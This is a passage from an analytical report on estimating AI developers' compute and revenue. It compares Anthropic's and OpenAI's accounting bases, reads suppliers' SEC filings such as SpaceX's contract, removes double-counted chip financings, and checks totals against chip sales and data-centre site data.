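By contrast, before 2026 OpenAI recorded only its 20 per cent share of Microsoft's equivalent sales, a form of net booking, and Microsoft paid for the computing. The Futurum Group consultancy's note *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that US accounting rules allow both treatments. Anthropic regards itself as the main provider and the cloud companies as distributors, while OpenAI regards Microsoft as the main provider.

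Even after subtracting partner fees, Anthropic's revenue isn't comparable with OpenAI's. Anthropic paid about 16 cents in fees on each dollar of cloud sales in 2025 and had to pay for the computing out of the remaining 84, whereas OpenAI had no computing to pay for out of its 20 cents on each dollar.

To put Anthropic's figures on the same basis as OpenAI's, an estimator has to subtract the cloud companies' part of the sales and the cost of the computing behind those sales. Cloud platforms brought in 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, as Hindustan Times reports, or about $7.8 billion. If those sales also accounted for 48 per cent of the $2.4 billion cost of serving customers, the computing behind them cost about $1.1 billion.

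| Basis | Revenue, first half of 2026 | Computing cost | Revenue per dollar of computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As Anthropic reports it | $16.3 billion | $8.95 billion | $1.8 |
| After subtracting partner fees | $13.5 billion | $8.95 billion | $1.5 |
| OpenAI's basis before 2026 | $10.0 billion | $7.8 billion | $1.3 |
| No revenue from hosted sales | $8.5 billion | $7.8 billion | $1.1 |

Anthropic's revenue falls by almost half between the first basis and the last, and its revenue per dollar of computing falls by about 40 per cent, although its customers, chips and prices are the same in every row. Comparing Anthropic's $1.8 with a figure OpenAI calculated on its own basis would therefore make Anthropic look far more efficient even if the two businesses were identical.

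Net booking lowers this ratio here because Anthropic spends heavily on research, which brings in no revenue, so the ratio for the whole company is much lower than the ratio for hosted sales alone. But for a company that spent almost nothing on research and made thin profits on each sale, recording a fifth of the revenue and none of the computing would raise the ratio.

The choice of basis also affects growth rates when the share of sales through partners changes. Anthropic's share of sales through partners rose from 11 per cent in 2023 to 48 per cent in the first half of 2026, so the growth multiple for its total revenue was 1.7 times that for its direct sales. A developer with the same customers that recorded only 20 per cent of its sales through partners would have understated the growth in customer spending by a factor of about 1.5.

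### The hosted computing and the April 2026 change

OpenAI's figures leave out some compute as well as some revenue. Epoch AI thinks its compute estimates change by around 10 to 25 per cent depending on how it treats hosted products.

Estimates of the computing used worldwide to run OpenAI's models should include this computing, but estimates of how much research OpenAI could do should not.

A comparison between developers should at least treat both the same way. Adding 10 to 25 per cent to OpenAI's total, to match what Anthropic's total includes, lowers Anthropic's stock from 68 per cent of OpenAI's to 55 to 62 per cent. Removing hosted computing from Anthropic's total instead has about the same effect.

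Epoch AI changed its treatment of Anthropic during 2026. In May it suggested that hosted inference would add roughly 25 per cent to Anthropic's compute, as if the total did not yet include it. In September it assumed that Anthropic's reported spending already covers the machines used for hosted inference. An analyst who applied the May adjustment to the September total would count about 300,000 H100e twice.

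In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their contract, and OpenAI no longer receives a share of Microsoft's revenue from hosting OpenAI models. If Microsoft sells $2 billion of this service in a year, OpenAI's revenue is $400 million lower than under the old terms, even though customers use the models just as much and on the same chips.

This creates a break in OpenAI's revenue series. Suppose a developer has $10 billion of direct sales and $5 billion of hosted sales, and reports $11 billion under the old terms. If both kinds of sales double the next year and the developer gets no share of hosted sales that year, it reports $20 billion. Its reported revenue has grown 1.8-fold, while its customers' spending has doubled. Under the old terms, anyone who learned the size of OpenAI's share could also multiply it by five to calculate Microsoft's hosted sales, but the accounts no longer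 include that share.

The change makes the ratio of OpenAI's revenue to its computing a better measure of what the company earns from the machines it controls. OpenAI's revenue used to include money earned on machines that were missing from its computing total, but now both totals exclude Microsoft's hosted products. Amazon has also begun to host OpenAI's models, and an estimator would need to know the terms of that arrangement before treating it the same way.

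### Testing an estimate of Anthropic's cloud sales

Anthropic's prospectus made it possible to test Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's hosted sales. Epoch AI started from a press report that Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million in 2025, and that their fee was around half of the gross margin (the revenue left after the cost of serving customers) on hosted sales. It assumed a gross margin of 40 to 80 per cent, so the partners' share of revenue was 20 to 40 per cent. Dividing $360 million by those shares gives sales of $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion, and Epoch AI settled on roughly $1 billion.

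The confidential draft of the prospectus implied a higher figure. Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports that sales through cloud marketplaces were about $2.16 billion, or 47 per cent of revenue. Reuters calculated that the fees were roughly $351 million, or about 16 per cent of those sales. The two fee figures are within 3 per cent of each other, so almost all of the difference is in the rate.

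The estimate may not be wrong, because the two figures may describe different sales. Epoch AI estimated revenue from Claude running on the cloud companies' own products. A cloud marketplace can also sell software that the seller runs itself, and may charge a much lower commission for it. Suppose the commission was 3 per cent on such software and 30 per cent on hosted models. An average of 16 per cent would then mean that hosted models made up about half of the $2.16 billion, or $1.06 billion, which is almost exactly Epoch AI's estimate.

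Another figure from the draft makes this explanation less likely. Reuters reports that subscriptions brought in $789 million in 2025, and that the rest of Anthropic's revenue came from customers who pay by use. Even if every subscription had gone through a cloud marketplace, at least $1.37 billion of the marketplace sales would have come from customers who pay by use. Many subscribers are individuals who probably pay Anthropic directly, so the amount should be closer to the full $2.16 billion.

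Epoch AI's $1 billion estimate was therefore probably too low, by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. It could still be right if many customers who paid by use bought through a marketplace but ran Claude on Anthropic's own service. A breakdown of marketplace sales by product would settle this.

If the estimate was too low, the assumed margin is the likely cause. A fee of 16 per cent is half of a 32 per cent margin, and that margin is below Epoch AI's range. A margin that low is plausible for a year in which margins started very low. Tom's Hardware calculates that Anthropic kept 12 per cent of its revenue after serving costs in the first half of 2025, and 85 per cent a year later.

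The fee rate seems to have risen along with the margin. Fees to channel partners rose by $2.7 billion between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times. All sales, marketing and partnership costs in the earlier period were $120 million, so the fees in 2026 were between $2.7 billion and $2.8 billion. Dividing those fees by $7.8 billion of cloud sales gives a rate of about 35 per cent, more than double the 2025 rate. The true rate for the cloud companies may be a little lower, because the fees also cover other channel partners. New terms or a different mix of products could also explain part of the rise.

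An estimator therefore can't assume that the fee rate stays the same from year to year. Dividing the 2026 fees by the 2025 rate of 16 per cent would give about $17 billion of cloud sales, more than Anthropic's entire revenue for the half-year. Epoch AI's assumed range of 20 to 40 per cent was too high for 2025, but applying it to the 2026 fees would have given $7 billion to $14 billion, which includes the correct figure.

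The correction also raises the estimate of how much compute hosted Claude used. Epoch AI had inferred that it took roughly 10 per cent of Anthropic's total. If hosted Claude made up 47 per cent of sales and cost as much to serve per dollar of revenue as direct sales did, it took up to 21 per cent in the first half of 2025, when serving customers used at most 44 per cent of Anthropic's computing budget. The same calculation gives about 13 per cent by the first half of 2026, because research had grown faster than serving. Removing 21 per cent from Anthropic's 2025 cloud bill would lower it from 42 to 33 per cent of OpenAI's, so accounting differences explain even less of the mismatch between Anthropic's power and its spending than they seemed to.

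### Tokens as a measure of output

Counting tokens avoids the choice between gross and net revenue. A token counts the same whether a customer generates it through Microsoft or directly through OpenAI. Token counts also don't fall when a developer lowers its prices. Anthropic estimated that price cuts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, according to Sacra. Revenue grew by 47 per cent over that period and would have grown by 52 per cent at unchanged prices. The effect is small in one quarter, but similar cuts every quarter would add up to about 15 per cent in a year.

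Token counts are hard to convert into revenue, however, because the price per token varies. Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for Sonnet 5.5, and five times as much for Fable 5.1. It charges less for repeated inputs and for work that can wait. Subscriptions, which aren't priced by the token, made up 21 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

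Tokens are also a poor measure of computing, because the operations per token depend on the model's active parameters, which developers of closed models rarely publish. They also depend on the length of the text, to a degree that varies by model. In tests listed in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the delay before the first token of an answer grew with the square of the input length for GPT-5.6 but almost in proportion to it for Claude 5. Delay is only an indirect sign of computing, but the tests suggest that the computing needed for an extra token in a long document differs between developers.

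Companies also split text into tokens differently, so a billion tokens at one developer may contain more text than a billion at another. Public rankings cover only part of the market. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, ranked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna third by tokens and Claude Opus 5 ninth for a week in August 2026. That ranking leaves out customers who go directly to a developer or a cloud company. Sacra also notes OpenRouter's warning that token volume doesn't correspond directly to requests, users or spending.

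A chip shortage makes any measure of output harder to interpret. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an analysis by Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla, which finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. When developers can't serve everyone, the number of tokens they process reflects the capacity they gave to customers, and demand may be growing faster than that number.

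Developers also use tokens that they don't sell. In one biology project, about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours. A customer would have paid between $840 and $4,200 for these at Opus 5.5 prices, depending on the mix of input and output, but Anthropic earns no revenue from its own use. Such use may be growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled roughly every month. Revenue leaves out this computing, and so does a published token count that covers only customers.

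## Recovering missing amounts from suppliers' and lenders' filings

Every payment a developer makes for computing is revenue for another company, and every loan behind its equipment is a lender's asset. Companies whose shares or bonds trade publicly in the United States must file accounts and disclose important contracts, so outsiders can recover part of a private developer's spending from the filings of companies it does business with. For example, until Anthropic's prospectus became public, much of what outsiders knew about its computing contracts came from its suppliers, landlords and lenders. Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had submitted a confidential draft of the prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator.

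### Searching for one developer

The search starts with a list of every company that might have a contract with the AI developer. For Anthropic, the list includes the cloud companies Amazon, Google, SpaceX and CoreWeave, the data-centre developer TeraWulf, the chip designer Broadcom, and lenders such as Apollo. It should also include investors, since Amazon and Google sell computing to Anthropic and own part of it. Press releases are the best source of names, and the filings usually add more.

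The next step is to search these companies' filings for the developer's name. EDGAR, the SEC's public database, has full-text search. Cape Fear Advisors searched it for "Anthropic" and counted 999 filings between 1 January and 17 July 2026, none of them by Anthropic. Most come from investment funds listing their holdings and have nothing to do with computing. One fund, Destiny Tech100, valued its exposure to Anthropic at $134 million, about 18 per cent of its assets, which is useful for valuing Anthropic's shares but not for estimating its compute. An estimator can avoid most of these results by searching only annual and quarterly reports, prospectuses and 8-Ks (reports that companies file soon after an important event).

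Repeating the search is worthwhile because some documents become public late. In a letter on 29 May, the SEC's staff asked SpaceX what consideration it had given to filing its agreement with Anthropic as a material contract. The letter became public only on 13 July.

For each amount, the estimator should record the period it covers and its legal status: whether the parties have signed, whether either can cancel, and whether the money is due only if something goes wrong. These details can change within weeks. *Anthropic's S-1* (Smalera, 2026), a reconstruction of Anthropic's finances from public records, put the financing for the company's Google chips at roughly $36 billion while Apollo and Blackstone were still looking for lenders. The final figure was $34.5 billion.

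The length of the contracts matters even more. Smalera also lists the SpaceX contract, at more than $40 billion over three years, and a commitment to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years. The three contracts total over $175 billion. Spread over their terms, they average about $33 billion a year, though they start at different times.

Suppliers often leave out the customer's name, so the estimator has to match their filings to other documents. Cape Fear Advisors found that Broadcom, in its 8-K on the chip financing, called the company whose payments it was guaranteeing "a customer". But Broadcom named Anthropic in a joint press release with Apollo and Blackstone. Both documents describe the same transaction, so the customer can safely be identified as Anthropic.

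A filing that describes a customer without naming it is weaker evidence. Nvidia stated in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" had contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI takes this to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. This is probably right, but Nvidia gave no amount, so the disclosure does little to improve an estimate of OpenAI's spending.

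The table shows what such a search could find for Anthropic by mid-July 2026. The entries for TeraWulf, Broadcom, CoreWeave and Google rely on Cape Fear Advisors' reading of the documents.

| Counterparty | Amount | Where it appears | Period | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month | Prospectus, naming Anthropic | To May 2029 | Either side can cancel with 90 days' notice |
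| TeraWulf | About 401 MW in Kentucky | 8-K, naming Anthropic | 20 years, with delivery from late 2027 | Signed lease, not yet commenced |
| Broadcom | Up to $29 billion | 8-K, "a customer" | Five-year chip lease | Due only if Anthropic stops paying |
| CoreWeave | About $6.8 billion | Press release only | Several years | Announced contract |
| Amazon | More than $100 billion | Announcement | Ten years | Announced commitment |
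| Google | Up to one million chips, over 1 GW | Press reports; part of Google's total cloud backlog | Not stated | Reported contract |

TeraWulf's 401 megawatts for Anthropic are at a separate site from its 378-megawatt Lake Mariner site, so a count of Anthropic's future capacity should include both. Anthropic leases the first site directly and uses Lake Mariner through Fluidstack. If the 401 megawatts are IT power, they would support about 350,000 H100 equivalents at the average efficiency of Anthropic's chips in 2025, or 490,000 with Nvidia's GB200s. None of this capacity arrives before late 2027, and chips may be more efficient by then.

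Amazon's quarterly report gives exact figures for its investment in Anthropic but not for the computing it sells to the company. The investment includes $8 billion of convertible notes, and Amazon recorded a gain of $12.3 billion in one quarter, mainly on its Anthropic shares. Neither figure belongs in a total for computing. The gain is a change in the value of shares, and Anthropic can spend the money from the notes on Amazon's computing, so adding the notes to the cloud contract could count the same dollars twice. The report also describes a credit facility that becomes available to Anthropic as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute. If Anthropic borrows from it, Amazon must have delivered some of that compute.

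### The SpaceX contract

SpaceX disclosed more than the other suppliers. According to its prospectus, the main passage of which is reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while SpaceX brought the capacity into service. The 35 months at the full fee come to $43.75 billion, and the two reduced-fee months bring the total close to the nearly $45 billion reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

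The prospectus refers to capacity "across COLOSSUS and COLOSSUS II", but some accounts of the deal wrongly limit it to Colossus 1. Smalera, for example, describes it as exclusive access to that site, which is in Memphis and has more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. If Anthropic were paying only for Colossus 1's roughly 300,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), its price would be $5.70 per H100e-hour, about four times the price of long contracts in August 2025.

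SpaceX's amended prospectus, the *S-1/A*, puts the combined capacity of the two sites at about one gigawatt. That would be enough power for roughly 0.7 million H100 equivalents if the chips were Hoppers, or 1.2 million if they were Blackwells. Anthropic can't have had all of that capacity, because SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus II.

SpaceX's contract with Google helps to estimate how much compute Anthropic's money bought. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October 2026, provided that SpaceX delivered 110,000 chips by the end of September. If the contract covers only those chips and they are GB200s, Google pays about $4.50 per H100e-hour. At that price, Anthropic's $1.25 billion a month would buy about 380,000 H100e. At the 2025 price of around $1.45, it would buy 1.2 million. Converting a 2026 payment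 at 2025 prices could overstate the compute by a factor of three.

Customers must pay far less than the contracts' total value. The Anthropic and Google contracts are together worth about $75 billion if they run to the end. Anthropic could give 90 days' notice at any time, so its firm commitment was three months of fees, or $3.75 billion. Google can't leave before the end of 2026 and must then give the same notice, so it owes at most six months of fees, or $5.5 billion. These commitments total about $9 billion, an eighth of the contracts' full value. Cape Fear Advisors reaches the same total. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports $14.1 billion in contracted sales under SpaceX's cloud agreements in the second quarter. This is higher, perhaps because SpaceX had since changed terms or added customers, but still less than a fifth of $75 billion.

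Neither the firm amount nor the headline value is a good forecast. Anthropic is unlikely to give up scarce computing as soon as it can, but it may find cheaper capacity before 2029. SpaceX can also end the contract, and it reserved the right to take capacity back for its own use. If, for illustration, the contract had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each year, the expected payments over three years would be

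$15 billion × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64) ≈ $37 billion.

SpaceX later reported $1.6 billion in second-quarter revenue from its cloud agreements, according to SiliconANGLE, so Anthropic paid at most that much for May and June. An analyst who overlooked the start date and entered the full fee for all three months would have recorded $3.75 billion, more than twice what Anthropic paid.

### Bounding an amount that nobody states

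A supplier's accounts may put an upper limit on what a customer paid, even when they don't state the amount. US companies generally disclose how much of their revenue comes from each customer that accounts for 10 per cent or more, often without naming them. An unlisted customer therefore paid less than 10 per cent of the supplier's revenue. It also can't have paid more than the revenue left after subtracting the listed customers' shares, which is the tighter limit when those shares total over 90 per cent.

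CoreWeave had about $2 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026. One customer accounted for 45 per cent, another for 20 per cent, and no other for more than 10 per cent. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the two largest were Microsoft and OpenAI. If so, Meta paid CoreWeave at most $200 million in the quarter, an annual rate of $800 million. Meta's contract with CoreWeave is worth $14.2 billion through 2031, an average of about $2.3 billion a year, so Meta was paying at most about a third of that.

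This limit assumes that the two large customers have been identified correctly. If Meta was the 20 per cent customer, it was paying about $1.6 billion a year. The limit also applies only to the quarter's average. If Meta's payments rose steadily from zero, its annual rate at the end of March could have been twice the average, again $1.6 billion.

Even a loose limit gives a better estimate than the contracts' headline value. Meta's reported contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius cost $7 billion to $8 billion a year at their full rate. At Epoch AI's median price of $1.34 per H100e-hour, $7.5 billion would rent about 640,000 H100e for a year. Epoch AI used the CoreWeave evidence to estimate what Meta was renting at the end of 2025. It allowed a 25 per cent chance that none of the capacity was running, and otherwise assumed that Meta was probably spending less than $3.5 billion a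 year. Its median estimate is 91,000 H100e, about a seventh of the 640,000 implied by the contracts' full rate.

The shares can also help identify an unnamed customer. SpaceX attributed 16.6 per cent of its revenue to "Customer A" and 34.5 per cent to "Customer B" in its accounts for the third quarter of 2026, according to Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic*. Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) puts the company's revenue at $14.58 billion, so Customer A paid $2.4 billion and Customer B paid $5.0 billion. Anthropic owed $3.75 billion for the quarter under the May contract. Customer A paid too little to be Anthropic, which leaves Customer B. A person familiar with the matter also told Bloomberg that Customer B was Anthropic.

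Customer A probably wasn't renting computing and is more likely to be buying rocket launches or satellite services. SpaceX's AI division had revenue of about $7.56 billion in the quarter. If both customers were paying for computing, only about $0.1 billion would be left for the rest of the division, which includes the social network X. By comparison, SpaceX reported $818 million of AI revenue for the first quarter, before the Anthropic contract.

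Anthropic's $5.0 billion was a third more than the May contract required, so it had probably agreed to rent more capacity. Anthropic later confirmed this in its prospectus, which showed payments due to reach about $3.1 billion a month from December 2026. A contract's headline value limits only what the customer pays under that contract. Once the supplier reports what a customer paid, the estimator should use that figure for the period it covers.

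The method works poorly for very large suppliers. If a cloud company has $100 billion of revenue in a quarter, a customer could pay it almost $10 billion without appearing on the list. That is about as much as Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

### Removing duplicates from one chip purchase

Searching all the counterparties' filings makes double counting likely, because several companies record the same chips in different ways. In the earlier example based on Anthropic's June deal, a vehicle borrows $34.5 billion to buy chips and leases them out for five years at about $8.2 billion a year. If a cloud company also arranges the lease for the developer and reports the promised payments as backlog (contracted revenue it has yet to earn), a search could find five amounts for the same chips.

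| Entry | Amount | For capital spending | For annual cost | For compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maker's sale | $34.5 billion | Keep | Remove | Keep, as a number of chips |
| Vehicle's debt | $34.5 billion | Remove, unless the sale is unknown | Remove | Remove |
| Guarantee of the debt | Up to $29 billion | Remove | Remove | Remove |
| Lease payments | $8.2 billion a year | Remove | Keep | Remove, unless the number of chips is unknown |
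| Cloud company's backlog | $41 billion | Remove | Remove | Remove |

Adding up the whole column, with one year of lease payments, gives $147 billion for $34.5 billion of chips.

For capital spending, the best figure is the chipmaker's sale to the vehicle, because it equals what the vehicle paid for the chips. But chipmakers seldom report sales to individual customers, and the vehicle may not publish accounts. The estimator can then use the vehicle's debt instead, but should count only the amount drawn. Epoch AI expects Anthropic's vehicle to have drawn only about $24 billion by summer 2027, so entering the full $34.5 billion in 2026 would put most of the spending too early. If the vehicle's owners also put in their own money, the debt would understate the purchase.

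An estimate of the developer's annual cost should include what the developer pays but not payments further up the chain. If the cloud company rents the chips from the vehicle for $8.2 billion a year and charges the developer $10 billion, the developer's cost is $10 billion, which already covers the cloud company's rent.

The best source for estimating compute is the chip maker's entry for the sale, if it states the number and type of chips. If a supplier gives only the chips' power, the estimator can convert that to compute. Dividing the lease payments by a market price is a last resort because it can understate the compute.

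Some entries that look like duplicates cover separate assets. The project companies behind five of Anthropic's data centres borrowed about $15.2 billion for buildings, not chips. Adding this to the vehicle's $34.5 billion for equipment gives $49.7 billion of debt with no double counting. Adding the buildings' 1.43 gigawatts to the power of the vehicle's chips would still be wrong, because chips have to run in a building.

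### Contracts that the search misses

Anthropic's largest contracts are among the hardest to find in filings. Cape Fear Advisors judged in July that these were with Google and Amazon, which both report them only as part of much larger totals. Google's cloud backlog was in the hundreds of billions of dollars, too large to be a useful upper limit on what Anthropic had promised to pay.

The supplier's size is the main reason for this pattern. Anthropic's commitment to Amazon averages at least $10 billion a year, which is a small share of Amazon's revenue, while its payments to SpaceX are more than a third of SpaceX's revenue. A total based only on amounts that suppliers disclose separately will therefore tend to include contracts with smaller suppliers and omit those with the biggest suppliers. That total is a minimum, and the estimator shouldn't scale it up by assuming that the missing contracts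 resemble the ones found.

Announcements fill some gaps, but they usually omit the terms needed to estimate spending in a given year. For example, Anthropic's $6.8 billion contract with CoreWeave adds $1.7 billion a year if it covers four years, but less than $1 billion a year if it covers seven. Private suppliers such as Fluidstack may publish no accounts, so the estimator has to look for information about them in the filings of their landlords and guarantors.

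Filings also reveal much more about a developer's costs than about its revenue. Anthropic spends most of its computing money with a few suppliers, and each payment can be large enough for the supplier to disclose. Anthropic's revenue comes from many customers, who have little reason to name it in their accounts. Filings can still cover costs unevenly. The $5.0 billion from Customer B equals about half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and much of the rest probably went to Amazon and Google.

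## Checking totals against chip sales and data-centre sites

An estimate built from filings can miss a contract or count it twice. Chip sales and data-centre sites provide a separate check, because a chip designer sells each chip once and someone has to install it in a building with power and cooling, whichever company records the cost. Sales give a worldwide total, and sites show where some of the chips are.

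### The count from sales

Chip designers rarely publish how many AI chips they have sold. For Nvidia and its competitor AMD, Epoch AI therefore starts from revenue and works out how much came from each type of AI chip, using the companies' comments to investors. For each type,

H100e sold = revenue from that type ÷ price per chip × H100e per chip.

Nvidia, for example, had about $11 billion of Blackwell revenue in the quarter to January 2025. Epoch AI puts the price of a GB200 at $33,000 to $42,000. At $37,000, near the middle of that range, the revenue pays for about 297,000 chips, or 750,000 H100e. An estimator who mistook the same revenue for H100 sales at $28,200 each would get only 390,000 H100e. Knowing which type of chip was sold therefore matters more here than knowing the exact price, which is uncertain by about 12 per cent either way.

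Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hoppers and 3 million Blackwells outside China through October 2025, which allows a test of the method. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its total number of chips is only 2 per cent too low, but its total in H100e is about 7 per cent too low because it undercounts Blackwells, which are faster. Huang's slide lists 6 million Blackwells because Nvidia counted the two pieces of silicon in each chip separately, so anyone using the slide's figure would need to halve it.

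Google doesn't report what it spends on TPUs, so the estimate starts instead with the revenue of Broadcom, which supplies them. Broadcom had about $20 billion of AI chip and networking revenue in 2025. Roughly 65 per cent of that was for custom chips, and Google bought perhaps 90 per cent of those, so it spent about $12 billion. Epoch AI estimates the price of each TPU from its production cost and Broadcom's profit margin. At a 60 per cent margin, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500.

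The newest TPU in that estimate, the v7, costs Google about $12,000. Epoch AI rates it at 2.3 H100e, so Google pays $5,200 per H100e, compared with about $14,700 per H100e for Nvidia's GB200. The Nvidia price includes some server parts, so the true gap is smaller, but converting all of Google's chip spending at Nvidia's prices would still badly underestimate its computing power.

Epoch AI bases its count for Amazon mainly on the company's own disclosure, and its count for Huawei on other analysts' estimates. The counts for all the designers add up to about 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, more than half of it during that year. Epoch AI leaves out several smaller families of chips, including Meta's and Microsoft's own designs, which it thinks make up less than 10 per cent of the world's stock. It also doesn't subtract failed or retired chips, which raises the total.

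Splitting the total among owners can introduce further errors. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had counted Oracle's Nvidia chips twice, under Oracle and under "Other", which inflated its total for all owners by about 1 million H100e. The correction brought the owners' total into line with the sales total.

### A ceiling on the developers' estimates

Developers can't be using more chips than are in operation. Epoch AI estimates the operating stock from total sales up to an earlier date. For the end of 2025, a one-quarter lag gives the total sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100e, and a two-quarter lag gives the total sold by the end of June, about 12 million.

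There is little direct evidence on which lag is right. Many buyers of GB200 systems had to wait months in early 2025 because the racks overheated, so the lag was probably longer than usual then. But buyers have little reason to keep ordering chips they can't install, and Epoch AI argues that continued sales growth is a sign that no severe bottleneck lasted long.

Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceX's AI laboratory add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. The upper ends of their intervals add up to 8.9 million.

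| World stock, end of 2025 | H100e | Share taken by the medians | Share taken by the upper ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold | 20 million | 31% | 44% |
| Operating, one-quarter lag | 16 million | 38% | 56% |
| Operating, two-quarter lag | 12 million | 51% | 74% |

The five estimates pass this test easily, but the test is weak because all five could be 90 per cent too high and still fall below the lowest ceiling. The test is more useful for checking estimates based on announced contracts, which can include chips that nobody has made yet.

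The ceiling also has to be for the same date as the estimates. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom shipped TPUs with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than half of all the TPU computing power Google owned at the end of 2025.

### The count from sites

Epoch AI studies individual sites using satellite images, permits and company statements. It distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse by the combination of cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation that connects the site to the grid. In the United States, owners normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, which lists the number of generators and the power each can supply. These figures are only a rough guide to the site's capacity, because some of the largest sites have far less backup power than they use at their peak.

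Installed cooling equipment is better evidence of what a site can run now. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and the number of fans, and then calculates

IT power = number of units × capacity per unit ÷ cooling overhead.

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, seven cooling towers with two fans each gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling capacity. The water flow stated in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

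Epoch AI expects its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a much larger error. When Epoch AI mistook the air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, its model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Comparing several kinds of evidence helps to catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, estimates from six sources ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

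Estimating a data centre's computing capacity from its power capacity requires knowing which type of chip it uses. Where the owner hasn't disclosed this, Epoch AI assumes that the site contains the chips the owner was buying one quarter earlier. The site count therefore depends partly on the sales count, and a mistake about which chips a company bought can affect both.

### Project Rainier

Data on a site can inform an estimate for one developer, as with Project Rainier, Amazon's programme of data centres for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the project's campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, equivalent to 470,000 H100s. The estimate combines satellite data with Amazon's statements that it had nearly 500,000 chips there in October and planned to reach a million by the end of the year.

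If Anthropic was the only user, as seems likely, this campus supplied 39 per cent of the 1.19 million H100e in Epoch AI's median estimate for the company. The figure is useful because it doesn't depend on OpenAI's memo about Anthropic's power or on the price Anthropic paid. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, had about 200,000 H100e and probably also served Anthropic. Together the two sites had roughly 670,000 H100e.

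Anthropic also rented large numbers of Nvidia chips and TPUs. If its total was 842,000 H100e, the lower end of Epoch AI's interval, just 170,000 would remain for those chips and any Trainium chips at other sites. A total of one million would leave 330,000, and the median would leave 520,000. The lowest estimates therefore look doubtful, but the site data aren't enough to tell whether Anthropic had 1 million or 1.2 million.

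The estimate of Anthropic's mix of chips may also need a small correction. If both sites were full of Trainium2 chips for Anthropic, those chips drew about 900 megawatts, or 65 per cent of its estimated power rather than the assumed 52 per cent. Trainium2 is less efficient than the rest of Anthropic's chips, so the median would fall to about 1.15 million H100e.

The sites were a much worse guide to Amazon's total. In January 2026 Epoch AI used them to estimate that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. A month later Amazon disclosed that it had deployed just over 1.4 million. Epoch AI's estimate depended on the two sites' share of Anthropic's Trainium2 chips and Anthropic's share of Amazon's total, and outsiders could only guess at both. By Amazon's figure, the two sites would have held about 74 per cent of its Trainium2 chips, so either Amazon had few elsewhere or the site estimates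 were somewhat too high.

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated that New Carlisle had grown to 818,000 H100e and 1,037 megawatts of IT power, more power than any other AI data centre in its database.

### How much the site databases cover

Public databases of sites are recent and incomplete. Pilz and colleagues presented an early dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) and used it to study the power needs and ownership of large AI systems. Epoch AI's current database covered 13 large American sites when it launched in November 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimated their combined capacity at about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, or 15 per cent of the computing power that chip designers had delivered by then.

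A year later the database covered 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that these sites held 46 per cent of the world's operating AI computing on 3 December 2026, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. Dividing the sites' capacity by this share would give a world total, but with that interval the total could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3.3 times the known capacity. The total also wouldn't be an independent check on chip sales, because Epoch AI calculates the share by comparing its sites with those sales.

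The missing sites tend to be small, because Epoch AI looks mainly for large ones. Together, the many data centres below 100 megawatts could hold a lot of computing capacity. Some large sites are also hard to measure. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, have no obvious cooling equipment outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

Epoch AI's coverage is weaker in countries that publish fewer permits. Federal Reserve staff (2026) used its data to compare countries but treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds. There is no free database of similar detail to compare with Epoch AI's. SemiAnalysis also tracks sites by satellite, but it sells its model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

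### Owners and locations, but not users

Sales records can identify a chip buyer, and satellite images can locate a data centre, but neither shows who uses the chips, because the buyer may rent them to someone else under a secret contract. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* (2026) states that it tracks ownership, not use.

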